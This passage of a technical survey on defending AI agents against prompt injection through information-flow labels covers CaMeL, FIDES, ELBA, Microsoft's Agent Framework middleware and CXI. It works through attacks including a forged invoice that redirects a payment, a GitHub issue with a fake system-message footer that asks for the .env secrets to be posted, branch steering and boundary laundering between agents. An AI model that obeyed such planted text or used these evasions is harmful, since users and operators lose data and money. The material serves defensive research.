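A larger gap is the lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. Siddiqui and colleagues tested no attacks, and neither Zhong and colleagues nor *Ghost in the Agent* reports a test in which the attacker studied the system and changed tactics. Agent-Sentry's results come from replayed recordings with fixed attacks. This gap matters least where masking or regeneration enforces the label. For example, fooling RTBAS's screener can cause extra questions or failed tasks, but it cannot turn untrusted text into trusted text.

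It matters much more for NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry. An attacker who knew how NeuroTaint worked might send the same false claim in two separate emails. The causal test replaces one source at a time, so the other email would still be there to prompt the same call, and neither would seem to have influenced it. Against Agent-Sentry, the attacker could leave out the commands and send a more convincing invoice.

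## Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

If the planner never receives an email, nobody has to estimate whether the email influenced it. RTBAS hides text from the planner one step at a time. Other systems hide untrusted text from the planner for a whole run. The planner decides what to do using only trusted text, and separate components handle anything an outsider could have written.

### Two models and a controller

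In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model is the planner. It can call tools and reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted content such as emails and web pages but has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the results.

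Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The planner requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores the text under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text in place of the name and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the answer as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
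4. The planner writes a reply that contains the name `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may follow it but can only write text into `$VAR2`. The planner can delete the mailbox, but it never receives the instruction.

The summary needs the same isolation as the email, because a manipulated model can repeat the attacker's instruction in its answer. Willison makes an exception only for answers that software can check against a fixed list of categories. Displaying the summary is also risky, because it could contain an image whose web address includes private data, and loading the image would send that data to the attacker's server. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the user to copy text back into the chat, where it would be treated as the user's own.

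Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

### Passing values by name

Costa and colleagues give a formal version of this technique, called variable passing. When a tool returns a value *v*, the software creates a new name *x*, stores *v* under it, and adds only *x* to the conversation history. The model can then use *x* as an argument in a later tool call, and the software replaces *x* with *v* just before the call runs.

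A name such as `email_1.body` identifies a tool result and field, so the planner can choose the right value without reading it. Constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model may produce at each point, can ensure that the planner uses only names that exist. The planner can still pick the wrong name, and GPT-4o sometimes confused names in the researchers' tests.

Variable and field names must not contain text from untrusted data. In one of the researchers' examples, a variable's name includes a hotel's name. This was harmless because the user had typed the hotel's name, but if a field name were copied from untrusted data, the planner would be able to read that text.

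### CaMeL: the request becomes a program

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in Willison's pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the details, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has followed every step of the plan.

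Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but also records where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and writes the whole program before any tool has returned data. A custom interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities, but unlike the tokens in Hardy's argument, they do not grant permission to do anything. They are closer to the integrity and confidentiality labels that list possible writers and permitted readers.

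Writing the plan as a program restores much of the information about which data affected which results that a tracker loses when one model does everything. The interpreter carries out each operation itself, so it can record which values went into each result, as it would for `total = price + tax`. The quarantined model is still opaque, but it receives only the values that the program passes to it. Its answer takes the tags of those values, so an unrelated email doesn't affect them.

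Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. Because the program exists before any tool runs, other software can also inspect it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this to reject unsafe plans.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's design in a small formal language and gives an example that shows the difference between the two kinds of protection. In the example, a program sends a message with a fixed subject and body to an address that the quarantined model extracts from an email. Instructions planted in the email cannot change the subject or body, but the address comes from the email, so it keeps the untrusted label.

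CaMeL's planner provides control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this for agents as keeping execution within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it cannot add one.

The division also helps protect privacy, because the company that provides the planner's model receives the user's request but none of the tool results. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the user's own device.

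### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one call at a time, and hides data selectively. When a tool returns a result, the software goes through its fields and replaces a field with a variable only if

ℓ_field ⋢ ℓ_history

The software hides a field if its label is not at or below the current context label, because showing the field to the planner would make the context more restricted. Suppose the accounts agent searches the mailbox in a trusted context, and the operator labels sender addresses and dates as trusted. The planner sees each message's sender and date, along with variable names for its subject and body. The context label is still T (trusted), as it would be if the software had hidden every field, but the planner has more information to work with. If the context were already untrusted, the software would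 not hide any fields to protect integrity, since another untrusted field could not change the label.

The planner can sometimes make a decision from the visible fields alone, but the decision may be poor. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the transactions' amounts and dates but not their subjects. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the planner had read only trusted data.

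The structure of a result can also carry information. In another task, the agent has to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The software hid the channels' names and the messages' contents, but the planner could still see how many messages each list contained. Anyone who can post in those channels could therefore affect which one the planner chooses, even though the context label stays trusted. To prevent this, an operator would have to label the list itself untrusted, as well as the messages in it.

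An argument filled in from a variable keeps the label of the stored value, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument. The planner can also open a variable with the `inspect` tool, which adds the variable's full contents to the history and raises the context label accordingly.

### Tasks with fixed steps and tasks without

How much an agent can do without opening its variables depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the tools return. If D is the set of possible starting datastores and A(*d*) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the datastore is *d*, the condition is

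⋂ A(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in D

At least one sequence works for all of them. Their examples fit only if an argument passed by name counts as the same argument whatever it contains. All other tasks are data-dependent.

They compare designs on three email tasks, using the rule that the planner must choose every tool call from trusted inputs alone.

| Task | Ordinary planner | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model |
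|---|---|---|---|
| Send the top three emails to someone on Slack | Breaks the rule, because it has read the emails | Follows the rule | Follows the rule |
| Send a summary of the top three emails | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule, because it must open the emails to summarise them | Follows the rule |
| Create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule if it opens the emails | Can extract the details but does not know whether to create an event |

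The first two tasks are data-independent, although the second needs a model to read the text. In the third, the quarantined model can check for a meeting request, but the software stores its answer in a variable too. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no and then show it to the planner, but someone has to decide to accept that much influence from an outsider.

CaMeL can instead handle the third task with an `if` statement in the program. The interpreter reads the answer and either creates the event or skips that step, and the planner never receives the outcome. The email's content still determines which branch runs, and *SPA*'s program-counter label records this kind of influence.

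Branches do not help when the data contains the steps themselves. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the planner cannot write the program without reading the list. CaMeL's design does not let the planner read it. FIDES can read the list, but its context is then untrusted, so it may be unable to carry out the tasks. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but about 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

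Opening a variable can block later actions, so the planner should do it only when necessary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that has access to the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, Prudentia's planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. If it then opens the variable and the context becomes untrusted, the software opens all the other variables too, since hiding them no longer helps.

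Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a graphical interface, because almost every click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote complete programs for such tasks without seeing the screen. As each program runs, a quarantined vision model reads the screen, and the program branches on its answers. These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that did not run on a given attempt. CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches.

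An attacker can also target each branch in the program. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The program includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the quarantined model finds the fake one and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. The attacker does not need to add anything to the plan. A policy on the click's arguments would help little, because screen coordinates do not show what the click will do.

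### The Acme payment with an isolated planner

For the request "pay the October invoice from Acme", a planner like CaMeL's might write this program:

```
email   = search_mail("Acme October invoice")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What amount is due?", email)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account is it payable to?", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

The task is data-independent, since the same four steps work for any invoice. The planner has not read the email, so the decision to pay is trusted, but the other parts of the payment are not.

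| Part of the payment | Where it came from | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to call `pay` | The user's request | T |
| The amount, €4,800 | The outsider's email | U |
| The account ending in 9914 | The outsider's email | U |

The quarantined model follows the program correctly and returns 9914, and the controller pays the outsider. Isolation prevents the email from adding a second payment or making the agent forward the mailbox, but it does not protect the values that the email supplies. Some of Choi and colleagues' false records also got past CaMeL this way when it ran without policies.

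Whether the labels stop the payment depends on which ones the policy checks. Costa and colleagues' general policy for consequential actions requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted, so it would block the payment. For the payment tool in their AgentDojo tests, however, they used a version that checks only the call's label. This version lets an agent pay with details extracted from untrusted data, so it would allow the payment to 9914. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter rule, in which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. That rule would stop the false payment, but it would also stop the genuine one, because the amount comes from the invoice in both cases.

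A better program replaces the third line with `account = search_registry("Acme")`. This lookup helps here because the email stays in a variable and the planner doesn't read it. When the planner read the email directly, the software marked the search and its result as untrusted. Now the name "Acme" comes from the user, the registry's answer is trusted, and the interpreter inserts 2207 into the payment without the planner copying it. The operator can then require a trusted account and accept an untrusted amount, perhaps up to a limit.

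The planner would need an instruction to take supplier accounts from the registry, which the operator can put in the system message. If the planner takes the account from the email instead, the policy refuses the payment.

### When one agent instructs another

Isolation can fail when several agents work together, even if each isolates its own planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2 without policies. A coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent as tools. The user asked the system to summarize all job applicants' information and send the summary to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

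The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept the planted text in variables, so the attack did not change their programs. The coordinating agent's program then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats whatever it receives from the coordinating agent as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

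The researchers call this boundary laundering. An integrity policy in the notification agent would not necessarily have caught it, because the software there labels the entire request as the user's. More generally, the paper argues that, under mild assumptions about what agents can do on request, any such hierarchy with an untrusted tool violates control-flow integrity as a whole, even if every agent satisfies it alone. In all five trials, isolating agents individually still stopped a different attack, which needed to make the database agent itself read a private database.

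The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions in ordinary language, which the receiving planner may read. The other carries values derived from untrusted data, along with their labels, but the receiving planner sees only the values' names. In the accounts department, an agent could tell a payment agent to pay an invoice and pass the account number separately, still labelled as coming from the outsider.

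### Letting a sub-agent keep its tools

A quarantined model has no tools, which is more restrictive than necessary. Reading a second email or looking up an exchange rate may be harmless even after a model has read an attacker's text. Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, uses the labels to determine which actions are still available.

In ELBA, an agent is a Haskell function. The developer gives it a prompt, a list of functions it may use and the type of result it should produce. The model then writes a program, and if the type checker rejects it, the model receives the error and can try again. The required type also limits what the program can do. If the result must be an integer, the program can calculate but cannot read or write files. If the model obeys a request to delete everything before doing a sum, the type checker will reject its program.

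Each call to the agent function produces one program, but that program can call the function again and include its results so far in the new prompt. This gives ELBA an equivalent of the agent loop, which CaMeL's single program lacks, so ELBA can read a search result before deciding what to do next. A sub-agent can have at most the permissions of the program that created it.

ELBA uses an existing Haskell library called LIO for information-flow control. Every computation has a current label, which works much like the context label in FIDES. If a computation that has read a web page tries to write somewhere that requires more trustworthy data, LIO stops it with an error. These checks happen as the program runs, and the type checker ensures that the program can act only through functions that make them.

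Suppose the accounts agent has a sub-agent read the Acme email in a separate computation. The sub-agent's current label becomes untrusted, but it can still search for earlier messages from Acme or check that the items on the invoice add up. If it tries to make a payment because of something in the email, the payment function blocks the attempt because the current label is too low. The main agent can pass the sub-agent's sealed answer to a tool designed for labelled data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function for sending direct messages that applies a policy to the sealed message and its recipient.

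This allows agents to do more than Willison's pattern does, but it depends more on the tools having correct labels and checks. An attacker who takes over an ELBA sub-agent can use any function whose check is missing or too permissive, whereas a quarantined model with no tools cannot make a payment even if the operator has labelled the payment tool wrongly. Zhou and colleagues replaced a sub-agent's prompt with the attacker's text, so that the model itself gave no protection, and the label checks still stopped every attack. Because of its extra model calls, ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo.

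## Checking labels before an action

Labels affect what an agent does only when software checks them against a policy and refuses calls that break it. The best time for this check is just before a tool runs, when the software has the complete call with all its labels and the call has not yet had any effect. Costa and colleagues define two basic policies for this check, one for integrity and one for confidentiality.

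### Two basic policies

The integrity policy applies to consequential actions, meaning tool calls with effects that matter, such as a payment, a sent message or a file write. Let ℓ_f be the label of the decision to call the tool and ℓ_a the label of an argument. The software allows the call only if

ℓ_f ⊔ (⨆ ℓ_a for every argument *a*) = (T, any)

The call and all its arguments must be trusted, whatever their confidentiality. A single untrusted argument makes the join of their labels untrusted, so the software refuses the call.

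The confidentiality policy applies to calls that send data somewhere. Let S be the set of people who may read an argument, and R the set who can read the channel it goes to, such as the recipients of an email. The software allows the call only if

S ⊑ R, which here means R ⊆ S

Everyone who will receive the data must already have permission to read it. The two symbols point in opposite directions because a shorter list of readers is more restrictive and so higher in the order. If accounts staff and the finance director may read a note, the agent may send it to the director alone, but not to the director and Acme.

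The table applies each policy on its own to four calls by the accounts agent.

| Attempted call | Integrity policy | Confidentiality policy |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email gets the agent to delete the mailbox | Refuses | Allows, because no data leaves |
| An outsider's email gets the agent to send the supplier registry to an outside address | Refuses | Refuses |
| The user asks the agent to send an internal report to the finance director, and the model picks a supplier with a similar name | Allows, if the model has read only trusted data | Refuses |
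| The agent posts a summary of a public web page on the company's public site | Refuses | Allows |

The confidentiality policy alone does not prevent prompt injection, but it stops an attacker from using the agent to send data to people who lack permission to read it. The integrity policy alone still allows data to reach such people, but only when all the data that influenced the call is trusted. Costa and colleagues compare this to robust declassification, an older security property under which attackers cannot influence what a program discloses, so any disclosure can count as intentional. A language model's disclosures may still be unintentional, because it can pick the wrong recipient even when all its data is trusted.

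Requiring an outgoing message to satisfy both policies gives the strongest protection, but it can also block harmless messages. In the last row, the software refuses a harmless summary because the web page is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues treat the agent's replies to the user as inconsequential, so neither policy would stop the agent from giving the user 9914, which the user might then copy into a new request. A developer can partly prevent this by checking replies as well as tool calls.

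### Checking the context or each argument

A policy can check either the context label, which reflects everything the planner has read, or the label of each argument. These labels differ when the software fills in arguments from hidden variables.

If the planner has read only trusted data, and the invoice amount and account number are in variables, three versions of the integrity check give different results.

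| What the software checks | Pay the email's account, 9914 | Pay the registry's account, 2207, with the amount from the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The context label | Allows | Allows |
| The call and every argument | Refuses | Refuses, because the amount is untrusted |
| The call and the account | Refuses | Allows |

The last version is the most useful here, but someone has to decide for each tool which arguments must be trusted. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the call and the recipient to be trusted, while letting the message text draw on a web search. An outsider could then influence what the message says but not who receives it. This rule is reasonable for a news summary, but less so for a message telling a colleague where to send money.

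For confidentiality, a context check can be too strict or too lax. After the planner has read a private file, the check blocks even a public greeting. But if the private text is in a variable that the planner has not opened, the context is still public, and the check would let the text out. Microsoft's article on information-flow control gives an example in which the call as a whole is labeled "untrusted, public", but only two people may read the message it is about to post. Systems that hide data from the planner therefore need to check the arguments as well.

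### A malicious issue in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES works as middleware, code that the Agent Framework runs before and after each tool call. After a call, the middleware labels the result and updates the context label. Before a call, it compares the context label with what the tool accepts.

Microsoft's announcement demonstrates this with an agent that sorts the issues (bug reports and requests) in a public GitHub repository. The code gives its four tools these labels and limits:

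| Tool | Setting |
|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Returns the issue as untrusted, and as public if the repository is public |
| `read_file` | Returns the file's contents as private |
| `post_comment` | Accepts only a public context |
| `write_file` | Does not accept an untrusted context |

An attacker opens an issue that looks like an ordinary report of a failed build, with a footer that imitates a system message. In the footer, the attacker claims that a maintainer has authorised access to the project's secrets, and asks the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords and keys, and post its contents as a comment. The walkthrough assumes that the model follows these instructions.

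| Call | What the middleware does | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Allows it and labels the result untrusted and public | Untrusted, public |
| `read_file(".env")` | Allows it and labels the result trusted and private | Untrusted, private |
| `post_comment` with the file's contents | Refuses it because the context is private | Untrusted, private |
| `write_file`, if the footer had asked for that instead | Refuses it because the context is untrusted | Unchanged |

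The announcement's introduction also wrongly claims that the framework blocks comments while any untrusted content is in the context. The code restricts `post_comment` only by confidentiality. After the agent reads the issue but before it reads the file, the context is untrusted but public, so the agent can still comment. An attacker could use that to make the agent post a malicious link under the project's name. A developer could set `post_comment` to reject untrusted contexts too, but then the agent could not reply to any issue it had read.

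Another setting lists tools that may run in an untrusted context, and it includes only `read_issue`. That list cannot be complete for the walkthrough, because `read_file` runs there after the issue has made the context untrusted.

The example sets `approval_on_violation` to true, so the framework asks a person whether to allow either of the refused calls. By default, this setting is off and the framework blocks the call. Developers can also turn off enforcement while they test their labels on an existing agent.

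The example also turns off hidden variables, which the framework uses by default. With them on, the planner would never read the footer, but it would have to work from a quarantined model's summaries, which take an extra model call.

Microsoft describes the check on `write_file` both as a check on whether the path or the text came from an untrusted source and as a check on the context label. In the walkthrough, both checks lead to a refusal. Their results could differ when variables are hidden, because the planner's context might be trusted while the text to be written is not. A developer who relies on hidden variables should test that case.

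### What happens when a label is missing

According to Microsoft's current documentation, the default label for a tool without one is untrusted and public. In the May release, it was trusted and public. The version 1.26.0 notes on Releasebot list no further change to the default.

The new default helps with integrity but not with confidentiality. If the developer forgets to label the output of `read_file`, the contents of `.env` count as public under either default, the context stays public, and the framework's confidentiality limit lets the agent post the passwords. The documentation describes the new default as failing closed, meaning that a forgotten label leads to a refusal. That is true for `write_file`, which rejects untrusted contexts, but not for `post_comment`. For an agent that reads private files, a developer should set the default confidentiality to private.

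### A trusted file that an outsider chose

In the walkthrough, `.env` gets a trusted label even though the agent opened it because an outsider asked for it in text the agent read. Costa and colleagues' propagation formula would give the result the call's untrusted label.

The framework's result differs because a tool's own label for its output overrides the labels of the inputs. The label on `.env` therefore shows who wrote the file but no longer shows who chose that file.

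This makes no difference in the walkthrough, because the issue has already made the context untrusted. It also keeps the files that the agent opens after reading an issue from becoming untrusted. If the agent stored untrusted labels for those files, the labels could block useful work in later runs.

The difference matters when the result's label is used apart from the context. Suppose the accounts department keeps an old supplier list that gives an account Acme has since closed. If an outsider's email directs the agent to that list, the outsider has decided which account number the agent will use, even though purchasing staff wrote it. A policy that checks only the label on the account number would allow the payment. The same could happen if the file's name came from a hidden variable while the planner's context was still trusted.

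Declaring a file tool's output trusted is therefore safe only if an outsider can do no harm by choosing which files the tool reads. That may be true of a folder with one current price list, but it is unlikely for a whole code repository.

### Similar checks in other released software

GitHub has added labels to its MCP server, which gives agents access to repositories, but developers have to turn the feature on. The server then labels issues and files from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. GitHub Copilot CLI's experimental context label uses these labels.

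Microsoft's example policy for these labels stops the agent from posting publicly only when its context is both untrusted and private. This blocks an attack in which someone uses a public issue to request data from a private repository, without interrupting agents that work only on public or only on private repositories. But an outsider's issue can still influence what the agent posts publicly if the agent has read nothing private. The labels also treat everyone who can write to a private repository as trusted, including a colleague who pastes in an outsider's bug report.

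Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel also combines the two basic policies more loosely than Costa and colleagues do. It allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, it normally asks the user and names the people who would gain access. The software looks up the channel's members just before the call, so the check includes someone who joined that morning. An attacker's text could still prompt a misleading message to colleagues if they were all allowed to read the message's content.

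For tools without their own policy, Microsoft suggests using the annotations that MCP servers supply. The agent could always run read-only tools that use a closed set of sources. It could run read-only tools that reach the open world only when all their arguments are public, because a web search, for example, sends its search terms to someone else. Tools that can destroy data could always require a person's review. This is easy to set up but, like any use of annotations, relies on the server to describe its tools honestly.

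Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit for building agents, uses origin earlier, when it builds the prompt. According to Pydantic's *Upgrade Guide*, the toolkit keeps text from workspace files out of the agent's instructions if the file has less than "operator" authority. Depending on where the file is, the model gets either the file's name, so that it can open the file with a tool, or the file's text marked as data. Files have operator authority by default, so the rule has no effect unless a developer lowers a file's authority. The rule may make the model less likely to obey a stranger's file, but it does not check the calls the model then makes.

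### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Software that applies the confidentiality policy correctly guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data does not flow directly into anything an outsider can see. The outsider may still be able to infer some of that data from the steps the agent chooses.

Costa and colleagues define it by comparing two possible datastores, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that have the same public items but may have different private ones. They write this as *d*₁ =_L *d*₂. Let *g*₁ be the combined effect on the datastore of the steps that the agent takes when it starts from *d*₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

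*g*₁(*d*₁) =_L *g*₁(*d*₂)

The same steps must have the same public effect, whatever the private data. Non-interference, the stronger property, also allows for the agent taking different steps. If *g*₂ is the combined effect of the steps it takes when it starts from *d*₂, non-interference requires that

*g*₁(*d*₁) =_L *g*₂(*d*₂)

Suppose the company has a private note about whether it will renew Acme's contract, and two public forms, one for renewing a contract and one for closing an account. The agent reads the note and sends Acme the matching form, which is stored in a variable. The confidentiality policy allows the call because the form is public. The call also satisfies explicit secrecy, since sending that form has the same effect whatever the note contains. But Acme can tell from the form what the company has decided, which violates non-interference.

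A choice among *n* possible actions reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, so one choice between two forms reveals at most one bit. An attacker who can prompt many such choices can learn much more.

Enforcing non-interference would in effect bar an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had used a tool that might read private data. The accounts agent begins most tasks in a private mailbox, so it could rarely write to a supplier. Costa and colleagues therefore settle for explicit secrecy. Their definition also leaves out other clues, such as how long a call takes or how much data crosses the network.

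The integrity policy reduces this risk by stopping an outsider's text from triggering consequential actions. An attacker would then need an action that the operator considers inconsequential but outsiders can observe. A web search can be one, since a website's owner may see which pages an agent opens and in what order.

### What a refusal can reveal

Refused calls can leak information too. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a salary record under an attacker's influence. The software refuses, so the agent receives no part of the record. But the refusal may show that the record exists or what kind of data it contains, and the agent can mention this in a later message that the policy allows. Repeated attempts could show which records a system protects.

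Ordinary label tracking can miss this because a refused call returns no data to label. Chinaei's proposed system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls, including refused ones, and the data that passed between them. It links each refusal to the next tool call, assuming the refusal may have influenced it, and blocks any call that such a link leads to.

This will also block harmless calls. If the software refused a rent payment and the agent tried to tell the finance director, ARM would block the message. The published algorithm also records this second refusal and links it to the next call, so one refusal could block the rest of the run unless the operator limits which tools the rule covers. ARM can also miss a leak that passes through several steps before it reaches an outsider, as Chinaei acknowledges.

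The evidence for ARM is thin. Chinaei tested it on three handmade attacks, each designed to show one feature of the graph, and it blocked all of them. The tests did not use a language model. The simpler system used for comparison, which was not FIDES, missed all three attacks. It checks only whether a value has appeared earlier in the run. In the test of leakage through refusals, a rule blocked the read because of the file's name without checking whether the file existed, so the refusal could not have confirmed that it did.

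A simpler precaution is for the software to decide whether to refuse before it looks at the protected data, and to give the same message in every case. The refusal then reveals the policy but nothing about the data. If the decision has to depend on private data, the software could label the refusal private, like any other result. The existing confidentiality policy would then stop the agent from passing the refusal on to people who aren't allowed to see it, but the agent could still report the problem to someone who is.

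The integrity policy would also block much of this attack. The attacker's text makes the context untrusted before the agent attempts the read, so the policy would block the later message if the messaging tool requires a trusted context. The leak is more dangerous with tools that have only a confidentiality limit, such as `post_comment` in Microsoft's example.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Under the two basic policies, a trusted label is enough to allow any consequential action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues for narrower trust, in which a source may be authorized to supply one argument but not to choose the tool or decide how often it runs. His system, CXI, checks three things before a call.

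**Each protected field needs its own authority.** Protected fields are the ones that can change what the call does, such as the tool, the recipient, the file path or a mark that someone has approved the action. For each of them, the software keeps a set Π_f of everything that influenced its value. It accepts the value *v* of field *f* only if

every source in Π_f may influence *f*, and at least one source in Π_f authorises *v*

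For a payment to 2207, the sources are the user's request, which named Acme, and the registry entry. Both are allowed to influence the account field, and the registry authorises the number. The old supplier list could fail this test even though purchasing staff wrote it, because Π_f also includes the email that led the agent to choose that list.

Untrusted data can enter a protected field only through what Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release, in which trusted code validates one value for one field. For example, the log of a failed build can supply the path of the file to repair, but it cannot determine which tool is used, and the word "approved" in the log cannot fill the approval field. Other untrusted text can go into unprotected fields, such as the body of a comment, but it becomes untrusted input again if another agent reads it.

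**The exact effect needs authorisation.** Some arguments are small programs, such as a code change, a database query or a shell command. Even trusted text can still cause harm, because its effect also depends on the state of the system that runs it. CXI therefore works out the exact effect in advance and authorises only that effect. For a code change, the authorised effect includes the starting version of the repository and the contents of each file before and after the change. If someone else changes the repository in the meantime, the authorisation no longer applies.

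**The tool call itself must be authorised.** The software issues a permission for a specific action and uses it up before the tool runs. This would stop an email from getting the agent to pay the rent a second time, because the user's request authorised only one payment. The same check covers retries and scheduled calls.

CXI records all three authorisations, the policy version and the state of the target system in a single document called the action manifest. Any change to the call after the checks invalidates the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker might obtain approval for one action and use it for another. Version 1.26.0 of Microsoft's framework similarly ties each human approval to the stored call.

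CXI limits what the model can read while it writes each protected field, so that it is clear which sources could have influenced that field. With an open model, CXI can generate each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only the sources allowed for that field. With a model that runs on another company's servers, one step reads the untrusted text and extracts typed values, and a separate step writes the protected fields from trusted data and approved values.

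Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with simplified versions of other published systems on 20 attacks. Tracking the source of each argument stopped 12, and setting permissions for individual fields without recording which had been used stopped 10. CXI stopped all 20 and still allowed the six legitimate actions. The comparison shows that the checks cover different failures, but not how often those failures occur.

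CXI does not check who may read the data, so an operator would still need the confidentiality policy. It also takes considerable work to set up, because someone has to classify every field of every tool and write code to validate the values that may cross into protected fields. Santos-Grueiro's audit of policies for 24 tools and similar endpoints covered 149 fields and 141 tests of validation code. It initially found 18 mistakes, half of them serious, including effects that nobody had marked and approvals given in ordinary text. An operator writing policies for a new set of tools would probably make similar mistakes, and the gate would enforce the policy even where it was wrong.

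## Raising trust deliberately

Every supplier's invoice comes from outside the company, so a policy that accepts only trusted data rejects Acme's genuine invoices along with the forged one. An agent that pays invoices therefore needs endorsement, which means deliberately changing data from untrusted to trusted when there is a justification. Louck tested a system that protects an agent's long-term memory, with and without endorsement. Attacks failed in both cases, but the average task score across eight models fell from 96% to 77% without endorsement.

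*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Laundering also fits this definition, since it too changes a label from U to T. But an endorsement changes the label because a person or program with the authority to do so has checked a specified property of the data, such as "the supplier registry lists this account for Acme". The new label is justified only for uses that depend on that property.

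In the formal language of *The LLMbda Calculus*, endorsing a value raises its integrity label but does not change the value or make a secret public. If someone endorses account number 9914 by mistake, the account still belongs to the outsider.

### Two classical conditions

Declassification is the matching step for confidentiality, in which a program deliberately releases data to people whom its label would exclude. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition for doing this safely: an attacker who interferes with the program should learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that breaks it:

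p := u × s

Here s is secret, p is public, and u starts at 0 but outsiders can change it. An outsider who only watches sees p = 0 and learns nothing, but one who sets u to 1 can read the secret. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that attackers should not control what a program releases or whether it releases anything.

Cecchetti and colleagues added a condition for integrity called transparent endorsement. A program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read the information it contains. Suppose Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer, who endorses each bid on arrival. If the system lets Bob compute a bid from Alice's without seeing hers, he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" and win at the lowest possible price. The auctioneer should refuse to endorse that bid because it contains information Bob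 could not read.

An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the accounts department checks whether an email is from Acme by asking the sender for Acme's existing account number. A language model reads the reply together with the registry entry and fills in a field called "number quoted by sender". The model may copy the number from the registry entry, so that a sender who never knew it passes the check. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a password checker with the same flaw, in which faulty code supplies the real password as the user's guess. To avoid this, the model that fills in the field should read only the sender's reply.

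Louck uses "transparent endorsement" for a different rule, under which only a party already trusted on the data may endorse it. This prevents untrusted data from causing its own endorsement but does not address what the data's supplier could read.

What causes an endorsement to run also matters. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the result of an endorsement stays untrusted if untrusted data caused it to run. Otherwise, an outsider's email could prompt the agent to check a different supplier's account. The check would pass, and the agent would have an endorsed account that nobody at the company meant to pay. The planner should therefore decide on the check before it reads the email.

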